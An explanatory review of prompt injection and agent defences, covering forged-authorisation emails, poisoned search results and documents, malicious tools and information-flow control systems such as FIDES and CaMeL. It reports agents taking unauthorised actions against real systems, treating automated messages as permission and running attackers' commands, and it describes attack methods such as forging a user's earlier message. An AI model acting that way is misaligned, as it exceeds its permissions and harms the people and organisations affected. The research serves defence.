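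The experiment would be worth running because the best level of caution depends on the possible loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning about the open web halves s from 0.02 to 0.01 but also makes the agent ignore useful material, which lowers the average page's value from $5 to $4.50. With p = 0.001 and L = $100,000, the warning saves $1 per page in expected loss and costs 50 cents in value. In a sandbox with L = $100, it saves a tenth of a cent and still costs 50 cents. A model that applied the same caution everywhere would be wrong in one of the two environments. Without an experiment, nobody knows whether a warning would change s at all.

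### How much to rely on training

Unlike external controls, training applies to every input channel, including those the developer forgot about. It needs no list of approved senders and no decision about where each file came from. It can also leave ordinary performance almost unchanged, as RAISED lowered Gemma's benign utility by only one or two percentage points. Training also helps with attacks like the README one above, where the agent has permission for every action it takes and can only recognise that something is wrong by using judgement.

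The main objection is that training only makes each attack less likely to work, so an attacker who can try often enough may still succeed. A developer also can't inspect a trained model and confirm that a particular email will never hijack it, whereas a payment limit enforced by ordinary software holds whatever the email contains.

Under the expected-loss rule, with B = $5 and p = 0.001, an agent with Gemma's original s of 39.5% should read a web page only if a hijack could cost at most about $12,600. If training lowers s to 1%, the limit rises to about $500,000. But if an adaptive attacker succeeds 24% of the time, as in *PIArena*'s hardest test of SecAlign++, the limit is only about $21,000. That test used a different model and task, so the $21,000 figure is only illustrative.

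A company that relied on the 1% figure and let its agent control $500,000 would lose an average of $120 for every $5 page. Capping the agent's total payments at $20,000 would leave the company ahead at either rate, and the cap would cost it nothing in a month when its invoices totaled less than that.

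## Can an agent tell whether its environment is deceiving it?

An agent that is more careful on the open web than in a sandbox has to know which one it is in. Much of its evidence comes from tool results, files and web pages, and an attacker may have written some of them. For example, an attacker could add the sentence "this is a test environment" to a supplier's website. If an accounts assistant believes it and stops checking payments, the attacker has made the assistant less careful without giving it an instruction.

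The sentence is useful evidence only if it appears more often in tests than in real use:

odds of a test after reading = odds before × (chance of the sentence in a test / chance of the sentence in real use)

Suppose, hypothetically, that the assistant initially puts the chance that it is in a test at 10%, and that the sentence appears in 1% of tests but only 0.01% of real deployments. Reading the sentence raises the estimate to about 92%. But attackers who notice this can plant the sentence in real environments until it is equally common in both. The sentence is then no evidence either way, and an agent that still relies on the old frequencies is easy to fool.

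### Real systems mistaken for simulations

Agents have misjudged their environment even without an attacker deceiving them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security exercises. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that each model's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet connection open, and the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic later discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026.

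A perfect instruction hierarchy wouldn't have corrected the models' false belief, because the false description came from the people entitled to instruct them. The network's settings contradicted the prompt.

Agents are also unreliable when they look for clues themselves. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested an OpenAI model in simulated security exercises with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Within a single run, the model often described the same targets as real at one point and simulated at another. It spotted some real errors in the simulation but also imagined others. For example, it concluded that a 64-character string was fake because it had miscounted the length as 63.

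The model often wrote that it should treat its actions as real even if it doubted they were, as OpenAI's Model Spec also recommends, but it sometimes attacked anyway. Souly and colleagues caution that its remarks about simulation may have been an excuse for the attacks rather than their cause.

A more realistic simulation removes many of these clues. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents recognised a simulated habitat from defects such as a frozen clock and placeholder names for the crew. After the researchers fixed the defects, the agents stopped calling it a simulation in their reports, though they may still have suspected it was one. An attacker building a false environment could fix the same defects.

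### Contextual integrity

A false claim about the environment is one of many ways to make a harmful action look appropriate. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) analyses such claims using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. In this theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the norms of the situation. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer.

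The theory describes each flow of information by five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend to an agent's actions. Suppose an email asks the accounts assistant to send a supplier's payment history to an auditor:

- The sender is whoever made the request.
- The receiver is the auditor.
- The subject is the supplier, whose information is at stake.
- The information type is the payment history, or more generally the action requested.
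- The transmission principle is the condition that makes the transfer acceptable, such as the finance director's approval of an audit.

An attacker can supply a false value for any of these, for example by inventing the director's approval. Even if the agent gets all five right, it must still judge whether the action is legitimate, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement by claiming that a delay would lose the company an important client.

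Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to defences that only separate instructions from data. An email may truthfully state that a department head has approved a refund, and an agent that ignores all such statements will refuse refunds it should pay.

### Emails that claim permission

To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of professional emails, with the two emails in each pair differing in a single clause. One claimed that somebody had already authorised the user's email assistant to reply, while the other only invited a reply. Neither contained phrases typical of prompt injections.

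They ran two detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails and measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen email with the false claim higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1. The two detectors had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59.

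The result is unsurprising for tools built to recognise injection phrases, but a better detector would face the same difficulty. As *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out, a detector can't tell from text alone whether it came from an authenticated source. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likewise compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In one attack that researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, an email claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to process employee records. The attack worked in 50% of tests.

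Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave the emails to Llama 3.3 70B and to a version of it trained with SecAlign to resist injections. In half the cases the user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. In the other half the user had authorised replies. The table shows how often each model sent a reply.

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, false claim | Replies authorised, neutral email | Replies authorised, false claim |
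|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign made the unauthorised replies much more common, but the false claim itself raised the rate by only three or four percentage points in either model. The main failure was that both models replied when the user had asked for a summary, whatever the email claimed.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training targeted the typical form of injections and didn't teach the model to respect the limits of a request. In a separate test on 4,300 injections written by people, neither the original model nor the SecAlign version sent anything. The original flagged 89.8% of the injections as suspicious, as its instructions required, but the SecAlign version flagged only 54.6%.

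In a stronger attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails that presented a false context to an assistant running on the same model. The test covered 150 scenarios in which the user hadn't authorised any reply. After each failed attempt, a judge model explained why it hadn't worked, and the attacker revised the email. The attacker had three independent series of up to 15 attempts per scenario. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the fixed emails.

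Extra attempts explain only part of the difference, since the attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. The assistant had recognised that a plain claim of permission came from someone else, but it treated the forged message as the user's own instruction. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

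The attacker was less effective when it couldn't forge anything and had to rely on arguments, such as the harm that a delay would cause. It rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, but in some of those cases it had broken the rules by claiming that the user had agreed.

### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their reasoning runs as follows:

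1. An action may be appropriate only if some fact holds, such as that a manager approved it.
2. An attacker can claim this fact when it is false.
3. If the agent can't check the claim, the honest case and the attack look identical to it.
4. It must therefore act with the same probability, q, in both.
5. It makes a mistake with probability q in the attack and 1 − q in the honest case, and these always add up to 1.

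If nothing an agent observes distinguishes an attack from an honest request, it acts on both with the same probability, q. Raising q from 0 to 1 takes the agent from refusing every such request to falling for every such attack, so better training can't reduce both errors.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that the two errors are equally harmful. Suppose a supplier appears to request payment to a new bank account. Paying an honest request on time saves a $20 late fee, and paying a forged one loses $10,000. By the expected-loss rule, the assistant should pay without checking only if fewer than about 0.2% of such requests are forged. Refusing at higher forgery rates will annoy some honest suppliers but cost the company little.

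### What a second channel changes

The third step fails if the agent can check the claim. In the example above, an employee could call the supplier on a number already in the ledger. If the call costs $2 of staff time and always establishes whether the request is genuine, calling is better than paying without checking when more than 0.02% of requests are forged, and better than refusing when fewer than 90% are.

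The assistant in the email experiment didn't have this option. It couldn't verify a quoted message, and its instructions told it to send an email when appropriate without asking the user first. The 96.7% figure is therefore strong evidence about an agent that has to decide alone, but it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed if the agent could check.

Each check can verify only some things. A cryptographic signature can show that a message came from the holder of a particular key, which would expose a forged quotation from the user, but it can't show that the message is true or that nobody has stolen the key. The company's records can confirm a bank account, but not an agreement that no one has recorded yet.

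An agent can find out what the user wants by asking, but only if a person answers. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke GPT-6 Astra, Souly and colleagues found that the model asked for permission in 82% of runs. The software always replied with the same automated message, which told the model to continue using its best judgement. The model treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after recognising that the message was automated.

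A second model isn't an independent check if it reads the same false claim. In *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (2026), a claim of authority led reviewer agents to approve code they could see was malicious.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that signatures, questions to the user and outside records can resolve particular cases, but argue that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of contexts, while each check covers only some of them. Their theorem applies only where an honest case and a feasible attack look the same after all the available checks, and it doesn't prove that every deployment contains such a pair.

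Their reply is persuasive if an agent must assess every story on its merits, but a company can attach the check to the action instead. An assistant may be given endless reasons to pay a new account, but it has only one payment tool, and software can require confirmation from a known contact before that tool pays any new account. An attacker then can't avoid the check by inventing a better story. The trade-off remains, because the check still blocks an honest supplier who can't be reached.

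Even a clear limit from the user can help. In another of their experiments, which involved no attack, a colleague's email asked for both an authorised internal task and an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

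### False facts in search results and documents

An attacker may be able to deceive an agent without claiming any authority, by altering what its tools return so that the agent works in a partly invented environment. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this adversarial environmental injection in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*. They studied it in more than 11,000 trials, with software placed between the agent and its tools.

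An attacker can mislead an agent without controlling most of its search results. In one set of trials, agents used search results to judge 150 factual claims. With no false results, 7.9% of the agents' definite verdicts were wrong. That share rose to 40.2% when researchers replaced one of every ten results with a false one, 55.8% when they replaced three and 57.9% when they replaced five.

Tone was a poor guide to whether a result was true. False results written in a neutral news style misled the agents 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for formal ones with citations and 36.9% for rumours.

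In the other set, agents searched a collection of scientific papers in which the researchers had planted fakes that cited one another in a circle. An agent could waste its limited steps following these citations even if it believed nothing in the papers. Zhan and colleagues repeated both tests on five newer models, with half the search results false in the first test.

| Model | Wrong verdicts | Runs that entered the citation trap | Paper lookups wasted on fakes |
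|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |

These agents couldn't consult an independent source, so the test resembles the third step of the impossibility argument. One simple defence, a prompt telling agents to scrutinise tool outputs, cut how often false search results misled them from 41% to 14%, but it also cut the share of clean tasks they completed from 83% to 54%.

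Zhan and colleagues expect the danger to be greatest where agents find outside tools by their descriptions, or where they search collections that users can add to. They consider it moderate for web search and lower in sandboxes with a fixed set of tools. This ranking is their judgement, because they didn't run the same attack in all these settings.

Company document collections can contain false information too. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds the documents most similar to a question, and a model answers from them. PoisonedRAG (Zou et al., 2024) showed that an attacker could make such a system give a chosen answer by planting a few documents.

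Many current systems add a reranker, a second model that compares each document with the question more closely. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 500 questions, with the small and now outdated Llama 3 8B writing the answers. The reranker cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%. The success rate of injected instructions fell from 67.2% to 2.4%, but that of plain disinformation fell only from 37.0% to 27.6%, because a false statement that answers the question looks more relevant than a stray instruction. Yang and colleagues then designed an attack that needed only one planted document to remain effective against rerankers.

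### Tools that behave well until the last step

An agent that tries out an unfamiliar tool before relying on it can still be deceived, because an attacker can design the tool to pass the trial. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with TRUST-BENCH, a set of 1,970 episodes. In each one, an agent tries a tool three times and then proposes a final call. A malicious tool behaves plausibly during the trials and does harm only if the final call contains a particular combination of settings. Similar harmless calls serve as controls.

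GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, accepted 22.2% of the harmful calls and rejected 80.4% of the harmless ones. Two existing guards, ToolShield and GuardAgent, accepted every harmful call. The researchers' guard, VISTA-Guard, turns the history into a structured list of warnings and inconsistencies and assesses the final call alongside that list. Its best version accepted 4.2% of harmful calls and rejected 5.0% of harmless ones. On unfamiliar types of tool, VISTA-Guard accepted 2.4% of harmful calls and rejected 25.5% of harmless ones.

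The history was essential. With one model, the guard rejected 89.0% of harmless calls when it was given only the final call, compared with 18.8% when it was also given the trials. But much of that history came from the tool itself, including the warnings and mismatched identifiers. An attacker who knew about the guard could try to build a tool that returned consistent identifiers. Yan and colleagues leave such adaptive attackers to future work.

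### Signals an attacker can't write

Some facts about an environment don't depend on the text the agent reads. An attacker who can only publish pages, send emails or alter tool results can't change these facts, so they are a safer basis for deciding how much to trust an input.

| Signal | Who can change it | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment configuration, including the agent's tools and credentials | The company's administrators | Whether the inputs are true |
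| Network rules | The company's administrators | Whether a permitted site contains hostile text |
| Authenticated identity | The identity system, or a thief with valid credentials | Whether the person is honest or correct |

Software should check these signals directly instead of relying on a description of them. Before the Claude tests, for example, a program could have tried to connect to an outside address and refused to start the exercise if the connection succeeded. The models then could not have acted on the false description.

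Network rules also work regardless of what the agent believes. In July 2026, agents in AISI's tests took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* couldn't establish to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and is now adding finer-grained network controls.

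An agent can still treat what it reads as a reason for more caution. If a page looks suspicious, the agent can stop and ask, but it shouldn't gain access to the payment tool because a page looks safe. An attacker could exploit this rule to waste the agent's time, though that would usually do much less harm than a fraudulent payment.

The result of a check also needs protection, because it can be lost when one model summarises a message for another. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested models that approve or refuse actions, giving them the same claim of authorisation with and without an "unverified" mark. Removing the mark raised approval of risky actions from 5% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5 14B. Some other models approved nearly everything even with the mark. Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, so that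 it can't be lost unnoticed when the message is summarised.

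## How can software track where data came from and limit its use?

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what has processed it since. The software that fetches an email can record that it came from the mailbox, however convincing the email is. If software keeps this record outside the model, it can determine whether the email may influence a payment without relying on the model's assessment of the email.

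Information-flow control tracks data and limits its use by attaching labels to it. An integrity label records how trusted the data's source is, and a confidentiality label records who may see the data. Before the data reaches a sensitive destination, such as a payment tool, software checks the data's labels against a policy. The theory comes from military computing in the 1970s.

### How labels combine

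Most computer systems control who may open a file, but not where its contents go afterwards. A program that can read a secret file and write to a public one can copy the first into the second. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning proposed controlling the flow of information itself.

In Denning's lattice model, each piece of data belongs to a security class, and a flow relation defines which classes may pass information to which others. When a program combines data, the result belongs to the least restrictive class that still respects the limits on every input. The classes form a lattice, so there is exactly one such class for any two. In one example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and information drawn from both the medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both.

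If every step respects the flow relation, any sequence of those steps does too, so software can check an agent's tool calls one at a time.

Biba's integrity model, from 1977, used the same structure to prevent sabotage. Integrity needs its own label because a company may want many employees to read its suppliers' bank details but only a few to change them. When an agent combines data, the two labels follow these rules:

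integrity of the result = the lowest integrity of any input

readers of the result = the people who may read every input

Suppose Ana and Ben are allowed to read one document, and Ben and Carla are allowed to read another. Then only Ben is allowed to read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too, even if it contains only one sentence from that document.

### The low-water mark

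A program can also lose trust by reading. Under the low-water-mark rule in Biba's model, its integrity level changes each time it reads something:

level after reading = min(level before reading, level of the data)

A program may change only data at or below its own level. If a level-3 program reads a level-1 file, it drops to level 1 and can no longer change anything at level 2 or 3, even if the file didn't mislead it. Under the same rule, an accounts assistant that opened an outsider's email would lose access to the payment tool, whether the email was an attack or an ordinary invoice.

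Biba recognised that a program can lock itself out of data it needs. Only a restart restores its level. Biba's model included two alternatives. Strict integrity bars a program from reading any less trusted data, which would keep the accounts assistant out of its mailbox. The ring policy lets a program read anything without losing its level, but makes the program responsible for checking what it reads. An ordinary agent with fixed permissions resembles a program under the ring policy, with a language model doing the checking.

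### How FIDES works

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, presented FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies these rules to agents. It starts from the low-water mark but tries to avoid the lockout by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the task:

1. A tool returns a result with a label on the whole result or on individual fields. In an email, the date might be trusted and the body untrusted.
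2. The software compares each label with the label of the conversation so far. If adding a field would make the conversation less trusted, the software stores the field in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model proposes a tool call, using variable names where it needs the hidden values.
4. The software fills in the values, along with their labels, and checks the call against the policy.
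5. If the call passes, the tool runs, and its result inherits the combined labels of everything that went into it. If the call fails, the software blocks it and tells the planning model, which can try another approach.

The policy can treat parts of a call differently. For example, it may require a trusted source for the decision to send a message and for the recipient's address, while allowing the message itself to contain text from the web.

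When the planning model needs information from a variable, it can send a question to an isolated model, which has no tools. The software stores the answer in a new variable and still treats it as untrusted, because an injection could have influenced the isolated model. The software can reveal an answer to the planning model with little risk by restricting its form, for instance to yes or no. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request. The isolated model returns yes or no, and the planning model reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and names into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool.

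The guarantee covers data that an agent copies or transforms, which Costa and colleagues call explicit flows. Information can also leak through an agent's choices. Denning called this an implicit flow and gave the example of a program that sets b to zero only if a is zero. If b started at another value, anyone who later sees b can tell whether a was zero, even though the program never copied a. Similarly, if the accounts assistant delays payment to suppliers whose confidential credit rating is poor, a supplier may infer its rating from the delay. Costa and colleagues left implicit flows unprotected because blocking them would mean banning most publicly visible actions after an agent had read anything secret.

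### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with GPT-4o as both the planning and the isolated model. The table compares it with a basic agent that puts every tool result into the conversation. Successful attacks are those that remained after the researchers reviewed the benchmark's verdicts by hand. The other columns show benign utility.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
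|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policy | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy stopped every attack on both agents, but with it on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average. FIDES did worse in the travel tasks, where the policy allowed many tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding that text brought little benefit. GPT-4o also used the variables badly. Replacing it with o1, a stronger model, raised the share of travel tasks completed from 41% to 68%, though both models are now outdated.

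Many of the remaining failures were intentional. Several banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES refused because the file was untrusted. In another task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden, so the model judged the transactions by their amounts and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the agent had used only trusted data.

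The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels were right by design. A company has to label its data without knowing where the attacks will be. The zero also excludes attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its actions. For example, an email could still make the isolated model write a false summary.

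Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, on 20 May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes the feature as experimental. By default, FIDES hides untrusted results in variables and lets the isolated model process them. A developer can turn this off to avoid running a second model, and the checks will still block sensitive tools once the agent has read something untrusted. Developers can also have the software ask a person about a violation instead of blocking the call.

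### A labelled invoice

Suppose an employee asks the accounts assistant to pay this month's invoice from the company's paper supplier. The assistant looks up the supplier in the ledger and gets a bank account number, which is trusted because both the ledger and the employee's request are. It then finds the invoice in the mailbox. The email body is untrusted, so the software hides it in a variable. The isolated model extracts the $840 total, which is also untrusted, into another variable.

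The company has written two policies for the payment tool. The "company network" policy is for a mailbox that accepts mail only from registered suppliers. It requires a trusted decision to pay and a trusted account number, but accepts an untrusted amount of up to $1,000. The "open web" policy is for a mailbox that anyone can write to, and it requires all three to be trusted. The table shows what each policy would do with four possible payments.

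| Proposed payment | Decision to pay | Account | Amount | Company network | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and amount from the ledger | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Passes | Passes |
| Account from the ledger, $840 from the email | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted | Passes | Blocked |
| Account and amount from the email | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Blocked | Blocked |
| Account and amount written by the planning model after it has read the email | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Blocked | Blocked |

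The email has the same labels under both policies because it comes from outside the company. The policies differ only in how willing the company is to act on it. Under the looser policy, a forged invoice could make the company overpay its own supplier by up to $1,000, which the company could probably recover, but it couldn't make the company send the money to a stranger.

In the last row, the planning model may have copied the right account number from the ledger, but the software can't check whether it did. The email was in the same prompt, so the software treats everything the model wrote afterwards as untrusted.

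The labels can also be stricter than an accountant would expect. Suppose the employee had asked the assistant to pay whichever supplier had sent the email. The assistant would have to take the supplier's name from the email and use it to look up the account number in the ledger. The account number would then be labelled untrusted, even though the ledger was correct, because the email's sender had chosen which supplier to pay.

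Confidentiality labels work at the same time and can prevent honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to reply to his unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see those figures yet. Only Alex is permitted to read a reply based on both emails, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking.

### Where labels come from

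The simplest way to label data as it enters the system is for the developer of each tool to label its results. For example, GitHub's MCP server can label everything from public repositories as public and untrusted, and everything from private ones as private and trusted. But a private repository may contain a customer's bug report that an employee pasted in. The server would label that report as trusted because of where it is stored, but under zero trust, location alone is not enough reason to trust something.

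Developers may also forget to label a tool. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats an unlabelled tool's results as trusted and public, so one oversight can let hostile text through. Microsoft is considering the opposite default. Labelling tools correctly also takes work. To add a server to Microsoft's experimental labelling gateway, a developer must describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from inputs to results, and write or choose a policy.

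Sender authentication can provide labels for email. Costa and colleagues suggest using DMARC, a system that lets a mail server check whether a message came from the domain in its sender address. This would expose a stranger posing as the paper supplier, but not a thief who had taken over the supplier's mailbox. Cryptographic signatures can also provide labels, as long as nobody has stolen the signing key.

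Since March 2025, the MCP standard has let a server mark a tool with an "open-world hint", which indicates whether the tool deals with outside entities or only with a closed set of data. Microsoft suggests labelling the results of open-world tools as untrusted, and the results of tools that require a login as private. If the server doesn't provide the hint, the agent's software should assume that the tool is open-world, which is safer than Agent Framework's default.

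However, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains, the hint has several weaknesses:

- A server can lie, so software should ignore reassuring hints from servers it doesn't already trust.
- "Outside" might mean beyond one computer or beyond the company's network, depending on where the server runs.
- Many servers don't provide hints, and some clients (the programs that connect agents to servers) don't apply the cautious defaults strictly.
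- The hint describes a tool, while the danger depends on which other tools the agent has.

A single hint also covers everything a tool returns, so a mail tool gets the same hint whether it fetches a note from a colleague or an email from a stranger. In March 2026, MCP's developers had five proposals for new annotations. The most relevant, SEP-1913, was a draft by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. Another Model Context Protocol (2026) post says the draft would attach annotations to each response and let a session's sensitivity rise but never fall. This resembles a low-water mark for confidentiality. A better annotation would still be a claim by the server, which could be lying.

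FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. This is a significant gap for agents that use outside MCP servers, because GPT-5.4 readily followed hostile tool descriptions in Guo and colleagues' tests.

### Data that poses as a label

An attacker who cannot change a label may still be able to mislead the model about it. This happens in the agent data injections that Choi and colleagues described in July 2026. For example, the body of an email can imitate a record from a trusted sender. The mail software still stores the correct sender, but the model may believe the imitation.

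Choi and colleagues first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 157 cases involving emails, calendars, web pages and other data. The attacks succeeded 31% to 43% of the time with structured records and 33% to 100% of the time with web pages. The attacks didn't have to imitate the data format exactly. A conventional program would have rejected many of the versions that fooled the models.

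The attacks also worked on real products. Attackers could make three web agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, click a button the attacker had chosen. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) ran a stranger's command because they mistook it for one the project's maintainer had recommended. Requests for the user's approval offered little protection because they either left out what the agent was about to click or repeated the agent's mistaken explanation. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the web attack because it gave page elements random names that an attacker couldn't predict.

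The researchers then used a modified version of AgentDojo to run 108 data injections against an agent based on GPT-5.2. The table includes the strict mode of CaMeL, which splits an agent into trusted and untrusted parts.

| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random suffixes on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting tool calls (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
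| CaMeL with strict label tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

In CaMeL's normal mode, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug. When the isolated model extracted a value from a tool result, the software dropped the "untrusted" label, so the value passed the checks. A single faulty step in the code that carries the labels can cause the software to treat untrusted data as trusted. Strict mode, which also tracks implicit flows, stopped every attack but reduced the agent's utility by more than half.

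A program that checks an agent's history can be fooled in a similar way if it accepts anything that looks like a tool result. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) recommends trusting a value only if it was returned in response to a lookup the agent actually made. A planted message fails this check, however well it imitates the format. The stricter rule stopped the evasion the researchers had tested and caused no additional false alarms.

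### When everything becomes untrusted

The main objection to information-flow control is label creep. Labels only ever become more restrictive, so a long task may end with everything untrusted and every useful action blocked. If a share u of the items an agent reads is untrusted, the chance that its conversation is still trusted after n independent items is

(1 − u)^n

With u = 5%, the chance is about 36% after 20 items and 8% after 50. This can make an agent much less useful. In the FIDES tests, turning on the policy cut the basic agent's utility in the Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%. Microsoft lists the same problem as a limitation of its release, because a single untrusted item affects the rest of an agent's run unless the developer explicitly removes it.

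A company might try to limit how far the labels spread by dividing the work among several agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps by simulating more than 9,000 tasks with confidentiality labels. It measures the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after an agent had received some.

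Connecting agents directly kept this share lower than routing their messages through a central coordinator, which collects every agent's labels along with its messages. The difference was about 5 percentage points with five agents and sensitive data entering through four of a task's 20 tool calls. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them also lowered the share, but the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the labels from spreading, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to relax labels. Their simulation involved no language models and counted labelled calls, so it doesn't show how many real tasks would fail.

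### Endorsement

Endorsement is a deliberate step that raises the integrity label of data after a check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes it as treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. In the invoice example, an employee could compare the $840 with the order and endorse it as the amount of this payment, without endorsing the rest of the email. Declassification is the equivalent step for confidentiality.

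A person can't endorse every item, so FIDES allows a policy to accept answers that carry very little information. A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among 16 suppliers at most four, which is too little for an attacker to write new instructions. But twenty yes-or-no answers together can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a policy should also limit how many such answers an agent may use.

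Even a yes-or-no answer can do harm if a lot depends on it. If the assistant asks the isolated model whether an invoice is genuine, an attacker only has to change the answer from no to yes to get a fake one accepted. A restricted answer is much safer when the model only sorts emails into invoices and other mail, and the account number and amount come from the ledger. Costa and colleagues didn't test restricted answers on AgentDojo, because most of its tasks didn't need them.

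Untrusted data shouldn't gain trust just by passing through another model, so in *SPA* (2026) the isolated model's output inherits the labels of all its inputs. The system also applies labels to decisions. If an agent acts only because an untrusted email met some condition, the action counts as untrusted too. This covers the implicit flows that FIDES leaves out, but it makes labels spread faster, so the agent needs more endorsements. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) develops a mathematical guarantee for programs that include such endorsements.

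Better planning can reduce approval requests. An agent that knows the labels and policies in advance can look up the account number in the ledger before it opens the email, or skip the email if the ledger already has the amount. In one of the FIDES tests, the agent fetched a list of Slack channels it didn't need, and untrusted text in the list then blocked the rest of the task.

### Finer labels

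If one label covers a whole email, an untrusted body makes the date untrusted too. Labelling each field separately lets the agent use the date while the body stays hidden. *PACE* (2026) extends this to tool arguments, memory records and output fields, and records the origin of each. Before a tool runs, the system freezes a copy of the arguments so that later checks examine the same values.

Finer labels stop helping once a model reads several fields together. If the planning model reads a trusted order and an untrusted invoice and then writes "$840", software can't determine from the number alone which one it came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that labels could instead estimate how much information an output carries about each input. A company would then have to decide how much untrusted influence to accept.

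### Measuring what influenced an action

Researchers have begun to measure which inputs a model actually used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier parts of its text. It proves that, to a first approximation, an input can affect the output only if the model attends to it. But a model can attend to text without using it, and text that gets very little attention can still determine the answer. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate real use, and removes an input's label only if that input appears to have had no effect.

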